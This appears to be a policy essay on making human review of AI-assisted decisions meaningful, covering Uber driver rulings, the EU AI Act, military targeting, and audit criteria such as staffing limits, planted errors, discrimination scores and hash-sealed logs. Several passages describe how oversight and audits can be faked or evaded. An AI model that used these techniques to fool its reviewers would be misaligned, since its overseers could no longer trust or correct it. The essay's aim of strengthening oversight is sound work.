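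Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because two reviewers who look at the same alert on the same screen may add little more than one. Uber's procedure also required two people to agree, and the Court of Appeal was not persuaded by it. A wide exception covers police, border, migration and asylum work, where the two-person rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the settings in which a false match can do the most harm.

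No court has tested Article 14. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed this year to wait until 2 December 2027 before applying the rules to biometric identification and the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It would ordinarily require a private company using face recognition to find a shoplifter to involve a second person, but it would not require this of a European army using face recognition to choose a target.

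### What made the word enforceable

To win, the drivers needed both the word "meaningful" and a judge who was independent of Uber and could penalise it financially for an inadequate answer. According to the drivers' union ADCU, the District Court held in October 2023 that Uber had forfeited €584,000 in penalty payments by failing to give two of the drivers the information that the Court of Appeal had ordered.

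They also had a legal route to the records. Uber refused to explain its fraud detection, saying it was a trade secret. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023), the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. They had to reveal which factors the system took into account and roughly how much weight each carried.

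The burden of proof probably mattered most. The GDPR requires organizations to show that they comply, and the Court of Appeal treated gaps in the evidence as counting against Uber. The drivers did not have to prove what two employees in Kraków had been thinking. If the law had required that, the outcome might well have been the same as in 2021.

Metikoš criticizes the Court of Appeal for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company that says a human took part can therefore refuse to explain, although the person affected may need the explanation to show that the human did nothing. Metikoš prefers the broader view that the Austrian regulator took in 2020. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that could also weaken the protection, by turning Article 22 from an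 individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

### What is missing in war

Wars usually produce plenty of records, but there is usually no outside judge, and no rule that counts gaps in the evidence against the side that holds it. The victims are also in a worse position to complain. A family whose house has been bombed may not know which air force did it, let alone whether AI played a part, whereas an Uber driver knows who closed the account and can ask why.

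Military investigators can fill some of the gap. They have security clearance, can order units to hand over logs, and can question the officer who approved the strike. They could also ask, as the appeal court did, what the human review added in the case before them. If the unit could not show that the review added anything, they could record the approval as nominal instead of presuming that it was real. But investigators belong to the institution under suspicion and seldom have to publish their findings, so outsiders may learn little. The Pentagon, for example, has stayed silent about its Minab review.

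Courts sometimes examine airstrikes. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had been obliged to investigate civilian deaths in an airstrike that a German officer had ordered near Kunduz in Afghanistan, but it found the investigation adequate. A Dutch case is closer to the Uber ruling. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague held that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully in bombing a walled compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not sufficiently explained why it considered the compound a military target, and the survivors did not have to prove what the planners knew. American courts have generally refused to hear such claims, treating decisions about foreign strikes as a matter for the president and Congress.

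The burden of proof can shift in this way only in claims against a state, such as Crootof's proposed war torts. An officer on trial for a war crime must be presumed innocent, and no one should be convicted because a log is missing. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than it was for Uber, because publishing how a military finds its targets could get people killed. But the court's answer on trade secrets still partly applies. A judge with clearance could read the full file in a closed hearing, and the public version could give the time spent on each target and the number of refusals without revealing sources.

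## Criteria that would be hard to satisfy on paper alone

A military that had to publish how long its officers spent on each target and how many targets they refused could improve both figures without changing how they approve strikes. It could tell officers to leave each file open longer and to refuse one target in twenty. Both figures are very easy to fake, even though an outsider can check them.

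### What makes a criterion hard to fake

Faking compliance with a criterion should take about as many resources as complying with it. A unit that has to employ enough officers to read every file could still let them skip the reading, but it would already have committed most of the resources needed to do the job properly. The criterion should cover the system and its workload as well as the approver's state of mind, since even a conscientious officer can't check targets that arrive too fast. Someone outside the unit has to be able to check compliance, and a unit that fails has to face consequences, such as losing permission to use the software until it fixes the problem.

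American rules on cancer screening come fairly close to this. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories whose staff had an incentive to rush through slides of cervical cells. Federal regulations (eCFR) now let one person screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. The laboratory must record the number of slides and the hours spent on them. Paxton (2010) reports in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* that if someone exceeds the limit, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides screened again before it can pass inspection. A laboratory that hurries its staff therefore risks paying for the same work twice. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector, told Paxton that he finds breaches with a calculator, that the staff are always surprised, and that he had never seen a laboratory catch one itself.

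An inspector would learn much less from people's own reports of their attention. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Likewise, an officer could sincerely report that she had reviewed a file, and the log could show plenty of activity, even though she had never looked at the part that was wrong.

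### Review time and staff hours

A minimum review time is the easiest criterion to write and to fake, since officers can wait it out. The right minimum is also hard to determine. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that regulators had chosen the original limits on slides "without any scientific backing". She would start with the share of abnormal slides that screeners ought to catch, then set the limit at the workload where they catch that share. A military could set its minimum in a similar way, by timing officers on realistic files that contain known errors.

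A staffing limit uses the same minimum but is harder to fake. Suppose targeting software makes 100 recommendations a day, and a trial has shown that a competent officer needs 30 minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 50 staff-hours. Four officers working eight-hour shifts have only 32, so they cannot meet the standard even if they sign off on every recommendation. They could check 64 properly, or spend about 19 minutes on each of the 100. If the log shows 30 minutes for every recommendation, at least 18 of the logged hours are false or overlap with others.

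Even the 32 hours are available only if nobody takes a break. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) says that people screening cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then take at least 10 minutes off. On that pattern, the four officers would have about 21 hours for checking, enough for 42 recommendations, and the unit would need ten officers to check all 100. It is uncertain whether 20 minutes is the right limit. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time, and that many airports would find longer stretches practical. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center, describes a study in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

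The easiest way to get around a staffing limit is to count people who are doing something else. The laboratory rules scale the limit to the hours a person spends on slides, so someone who screens for four hours may do only 50. An examiner could check for the same problem in a targeting unit by comparing its roster with its logins.

A unit could also change what counts as one recommendation, for example by combining everyone in a building into a single "target package". Laboratories faced a similar problem, without trying to evade a limit, when machines began to select the parts of a slide that a person should look at. Regulators allowed up to 200 slides a day with one such machine, and for several years laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count them. In 2010 the regulators decided to count a slide as half if the person looked only at the selected parts, and as one and a half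 if the whole slide then needed checking by hand. A military might similarly argue that a file with an AI summary takes half as long to check. That could be true, but the summary might also hide a mistake, so somebody should test the claim using files with errors that the summary leaves out.

A staffing limit can prove that proper review was impossible, but having enough staff doesn't prove that anyone did the review or used the time well.

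### Independent information and forced cross-checks

An officer with plenty of time still needs something to check the recommendation against. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about legal work with AI, distinguishes two kinds of error in a machine-written document. A reader can look up a made-up court case because it appears on the page, but can find a relevant case that was left out only by redoing the research. A target file that describes a barracks but omits that the building is now a school has the second kind of error. Rereading the file won't reveal it, but a recent satellite image might.

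In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a very strict version of this criterion. A commander would have to hold fire without enough information to judge the attack "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Read literally, this would rule out most modern sensors, because software processes nearly everything they produce. A more practical rule would require at least one source that the recommending software did not use or summarize, dated recently enough for that type of target.

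A unit can fake compliance with a requirement for a second source by attaching one that nobody opens, or one that copies the first. Two reports based on the same old database entry look as if they confirm each other. An examiner could trace each source to its origin and check the dates for a sample of targets, which is slow but doesn't depend on the officer's account.

The interface could refuse approval until officers have opened the second source, as Holland Michel suggests. Researchers call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*. In the experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they reduced overreliance on an AI's advice more than explanations of the advice did, but they mostly helped people who already enjoyed thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people tend to find the most effective ones frustrating, and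 that too much disruption can make performance worse. Tired officers would probably learn to click through the second source too.

Officers would find it harder to click through a review if they had to record their own view before seeing the machine's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with written reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. An officer who pasted the same reason into every file would leave an obvious pattern, although a language model could vary the wording with almost no effort. A bigger difficulty is that officers who see only files the software has picked already know its answer. The queue would have to include some files the software had rejected, so that "not a target" was sometimes the right answer.

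### A real power to refuse

An officer whose refusals make no difference has no reason to look for errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about approving the actions of software agents, suggests observing whether a rejection blocks every path to the action and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. The author's own approval queue failed this kind of audit.

The easiest way around an officer's refusal is to send the target to someone more likely to approve it. An examiner can look for this by following refused targets through the log. If many of them were struck within a few days, the examiner would ask who approved them, whether that person knew about the refusal, and what new information had arrived. A new file number could hide a resubmitted target, but searching for the same coordinates or phone number would find many of these targets. The examiner should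 also compare what happened to officers who refused often with what happened to those who never did. This check is weaker because a superior can punish someone without leaving a record.

If nobody ever refuses a recommendation, something is probably wrong with the review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". That's a little too strong for a short run of approvals. But if one recommendation in ten is wrong and an officer catches half of the wrong ones, the chance that the officer would approve 100 in a row is less than 1 percent.

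### Refusals at random and refusals with insight

If an officer knows that examiners count refusals, the obvious response is to refuse a few targets without looking at them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject a model's outputs, but warns that a high rate of corrections doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. Examiners also need to know whether officers refuse the right targets.

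Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two officers each review all 1,000 and reject 50. One picks the 50 at random, so on average 5 of them are wrong. The other has some ability to spot the wrong ones, and 45 of the 50 are wrong.

| | Rejects at random | Rejects with insight |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 5 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 45 | 5 |
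| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong targets among the 950 approved | 95 (10%) | 55 (5.8%) |
| Discrimination score | 0 | 0.44 |

The *discrimination score* is the share of correct recommendations an officer accepts minus the share of wrong ones the officer accepts. The random officer accepts 855 of the 900 correct recommendations and 95 of the 100 wrong ones. Both shares are 95 percent, so the score is zero, and this officer's approval carries no information about the target. The second officer accepts 895 of the 900 correct ones (99.4 percent) and 55 of the 100 wrong ones (55 percent), for a score of 0.44. Both officers approve 950 recommendations and refuse 50, so a log that recorded only approvals and refusals would show no difference between them.

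An officer can't raise the score by following a quota. Approving everything or refusing everything scores zero, and refusing any fixed share at random scores zero on average. The score comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well people tell a signal from background noise. Researchers use the theory to assess baggage screeners, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

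A higher score isn't always better. Suppose a third, very cautious officer rejects 90 of the wrong recommendations but also 450 of the correct ones. This officer accepts 50 percent of the correct ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.40. That is slightly below the second officer's score, yet only 10 wrong targets get through instead of 55. The score gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although a wrong approval may kill a family and a wrong refusal may only lose an opportunity. Examiners should therefore report both shares as well as the difference, and somebody still has to decide how many wrong approvals are tolerable. A score close to zero does show fairly clearly that approval is nominal.

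To calculate the score, the examiner has to know which recommendations were wrong. In a war, investigators find this out for only a few targets, mostly ones where a strike has already gone badly. The alternative is to add some recommendations that the examiner knows are wrong.

### Planted errors

Airports already do this on a large scale. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) says that regulations in many countries require it, and that airports use it to identify screeners who miss too much.

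The European Commission's rules, as they stood in early 2020, address some of the ways to cheat. They forbid any warning that a planted image is coming. Systems that insert an image of an entire fictional bag should not show a screener the same bag twice within 12 months. The system must store each screener's results for at least a year, and the national authority must regularly check that the planted images are realistic and up to date.

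*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found about 79 percent of these. Screeners who did well on the planted images were more likely to find the real items, so the planted images are a useful test. Each screener had to see roughly 100 planted images before the results could separate better screeners from worse ones with even modest reliability.

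Exposing a rubber stamp takes far fewer planted errors. If an officer misses all 20, an examiner can say with 95 percent confidence that the officer's true catch rate is below about 14 percent, provided that the planted errors are no harder to spot than real ones. An officer who catches 14 percent of errors would have just under a 5 percent chance of missing 20 in a row (0.86 to the 20th power). Missing all of only five planted errors would show that the rate was below about 45 percent. At the airport, about 3 percent of bags had a planted image. At that rate, an officer who saw 25 recommendations a day would see 20 planted errors in about four weeks.

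Planting errors in a live targeting queue is more dangerous than planting them in baggage scans. If a screener misses an imaginary bomb, the machine displays a message and the passenger walks on. If an officer approves an imaginary target at a real address, another team must remove it before anyone fires, and a mistake by that team could kill people. Most militaries would reasonably prefer to plant errors only in exercises. Officers would know it was an exercise and might read more carefully than usual, so the results would show their best performance. An officer who approves a school as a target in an exercise is unlikely to do better when tired during a war.

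The easiest ways to fake meeting this criterion are to plant errors that anyone would notice and to send only the best officers to be tested. The first problem has arisen in American cytology laboratories, whose staff must pass proficiency tests. The tests use very clear slides because it would be unfair to fail someone over a slide on which experts disagree. Moriarty told Paxton that people had "gotten a lot better at taking the test", with little sign that laboratories had improved. An outside examiner should therefore choose both the errors and the officers, and test without notice. Real mistakes from earlier strikes would make good material because they would be hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

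A second person could also recheck a sample of approvals, but the recheck can become a formality too. The American laboratory rules call for a review of 10 percent of each screener's negative cases. In a public comment on such rules, Gill (2012) describes a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 tests in three months and reported that 33 of its 65 screeners had made no errors. Those screeners may have been excellent, but Gill thinks it more likely that the laboratory, which had a culture of high output, was fooling itself. The rechecked samples therefore need planted errors as well, to test whether the second person catches them.

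### Logs that an outsider can open

All these checks depend on records, and the unit under examination usually keeps them. The system that Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 would let a state keep its records secret for a time without being able to rewrite them. It works in four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
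2. Software turns each record into a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the record.
3. An international body collects the hashes and their times. The state keeps the records themselves.
4. Months later, the body asks for the record of a particular attack and calculates the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since.

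In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes letting the verification body investigate attacks that it picks at random or finds suspicious. Signs of trouble would include a reaction too fast for a human, or a swarm that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control. Altmann expects the technology to cost very little compared with the weapons.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* gives a weapon the top score for auditing only if a body outside the deploying unit can review the logs. For AI agents in general, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also logging the plans that an agent considered and rejected. In targeting, that would mean keeping evidence that the software disregarded, such as an indication that a building was a school.

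But a sealed log can accurately record an approval that was only a rubber stamp. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to show that a human and not a computer had ordered the attack, and the button-and-light operator would easily pass that test, since video would show a hand on the button. The hash shows that nobody changed the record later, but it doesn't show whether the operator exercised any judgment. The log becomes useful against nominal approval when an examiner uses the sealed times and refusals to check staffing or to see what happened to refused targets.

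The simplest ways to cheat are to lose the record or to use a weapon that was never registered. Treating a missing record as a breach would deal with the first, much as gaps in the evidence counted against Uber in Amsterdam. No rule can help with an unregistered weapon until someone finds it.

### Limits on area, duration and target type

Limits on a weapon's operation, such as the measures negotiated in Geneva and the time and area in Cook's factors, are easy to check against orders and logs. The easiest way to satisfy such a limit is to set it generously. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an American requirement that a weapon complete its engagements in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask for more human input. A weapon could search all day and still meet this requirement if the commander intended it to. A maximum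 written into a treaty, or at least fixed before the operation by someone other than the commander, would be harder to extend.

An operator could also get around a tight limit by renewing it without checking. If a weapon may search for only 30 minutes before a person reauthorizes it, the operator could click "continue" every half hour without looking at what had changed on the ground. Each renewal is itself an approval, and an examiner can test it in a simulator by moving a crowd of civilians into the search area shortly before the time runs out.

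An examiner can check a ban on attacking people by inspecting the weapon's target list and running trials with dummies. A state could still load a different list on the day of the attack, and the examiner would discover this only from the logs. Limits like this one don't help much when an officer is approving targets that software recommends.

### Which objections better design can meet

Critics of such criteria often say that measures become targets, as happened with the American slide limit. Under the rule, the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", but Moriarty saw some danger that laboratories would treat it as a quota. The rule also requires an individual limit for each person, based on performance, yet Bredt estimated that at least 95 percent of screeners had the maximum. Targeting units would probably do the same and assign every officer as many files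 as the rule allowed. Better design can meet much of this objection. Unless someone leaks the errors, an officer can improve a catch rate on unseen errors only by catching more of them. An imperfect limit can also still do some good. Moriarty considered workload limits one of the main reasons that the quality of cervical screening had risen since 1988, and thought them much more effective than the proficiency tests.

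Officers may also *recognize planted errors*. Some test images used in airport screening look wrong. For example, a bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found such flaws in about one image in six, using a simulated screening task with 83 professionals. The flaws had little effect on the results. Without the clues that gave threats away, screeners at that airport would have missed an estimated 12.8 percent of threats instead of 11.7 percent. Familiarity may be a larger problem. Buser and colleagues saw scores climb over four years and could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.

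An invented target file has more details that could give it away than a test X-ray does, such as a phone history that is too tidy. Officers who recognize a test file will look better than they are, so the test can miss a rubber stamp, but recognizing the file cannot make a careful officer fail. Replacing the test files often and building them from real mistakes should keep the problem manageable.

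Exercises that test targeting officers with planted errors also need correct recommendations, and examiners must count the mistakes on both. The airport system that Buser and colleagues studied recorded only whether screeners found the planted items and had no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored perfectly. Passengers would soon complain, but a targeting officer who refused every recommendation during an exercise might attract less attention.

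Secrecy is partly a technical problem. Examiners with clearance can see the files, as a judge could, and a government could publish a catch rate without revealing how it finds targets. It might worry that an enemy could learn from a low figure how to fool its officers, which is a fair reason to delay publication and perhaps to withhold which errors they missed. But this works only if the government agrees to let someone in. If it refuses, no criterion can help, and outsiders can at best stop giving it the benefit of the doubt. Altmann himself says it is unknown whether states will ever release the original records.

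Rivals cannot check each other's forces nearly as well as a government can check its own. Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack by itself, because its owner could load different software soon after the inspection. Checking attacks afterwards would work better, but only if the other side keeps honest records and hands them over. Even then, the records would show that a person gave the command, but not how carefully that person had checked the target. Planting false targets among officers' files would test this, but no government will let a rival's inspectors do it. Rivals therefore have almost no way to verify the quality of each other's approvals, and I see no design that changes this.

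A government could still adopt the criteria for its own forces, and allies could examine each other. A state that checks planned strikes on buildings more carefully loses some speed but wastes fewer weapons on the wrong buildings.

Strict checks take time, which defenders may not have when a missile is seconds away. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt systems that protect people from incoming missiles and shells, as long as a human supervises them and they never engage human targets automatically. When there is time for a human decision, the system would have to wait for one until safety required it to fire. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a similar rule for computer security. When there is less time than a competent person needs, the machine may act only within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, and those limits should normally allow only reversible actions. A missile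 launch can't be undone, as the Patriot crews found in 2003, so the exemption for air defense would need especially careful testing. Examiners could still apply most of the criteria to the decision to switch the system on.

An exemption doesn't help with a mobile rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. If the standard requires a 30-minute check, the launcher escapes and may fire on a town that evening. A unit could shorten the check by preparing files on likely launch sites beforehand, or keep more officers on duty so that no target waits for review. Some launchers would still get away, and a government that adopted the standard would have to accept that or write down in advance when its officers may skip the check.
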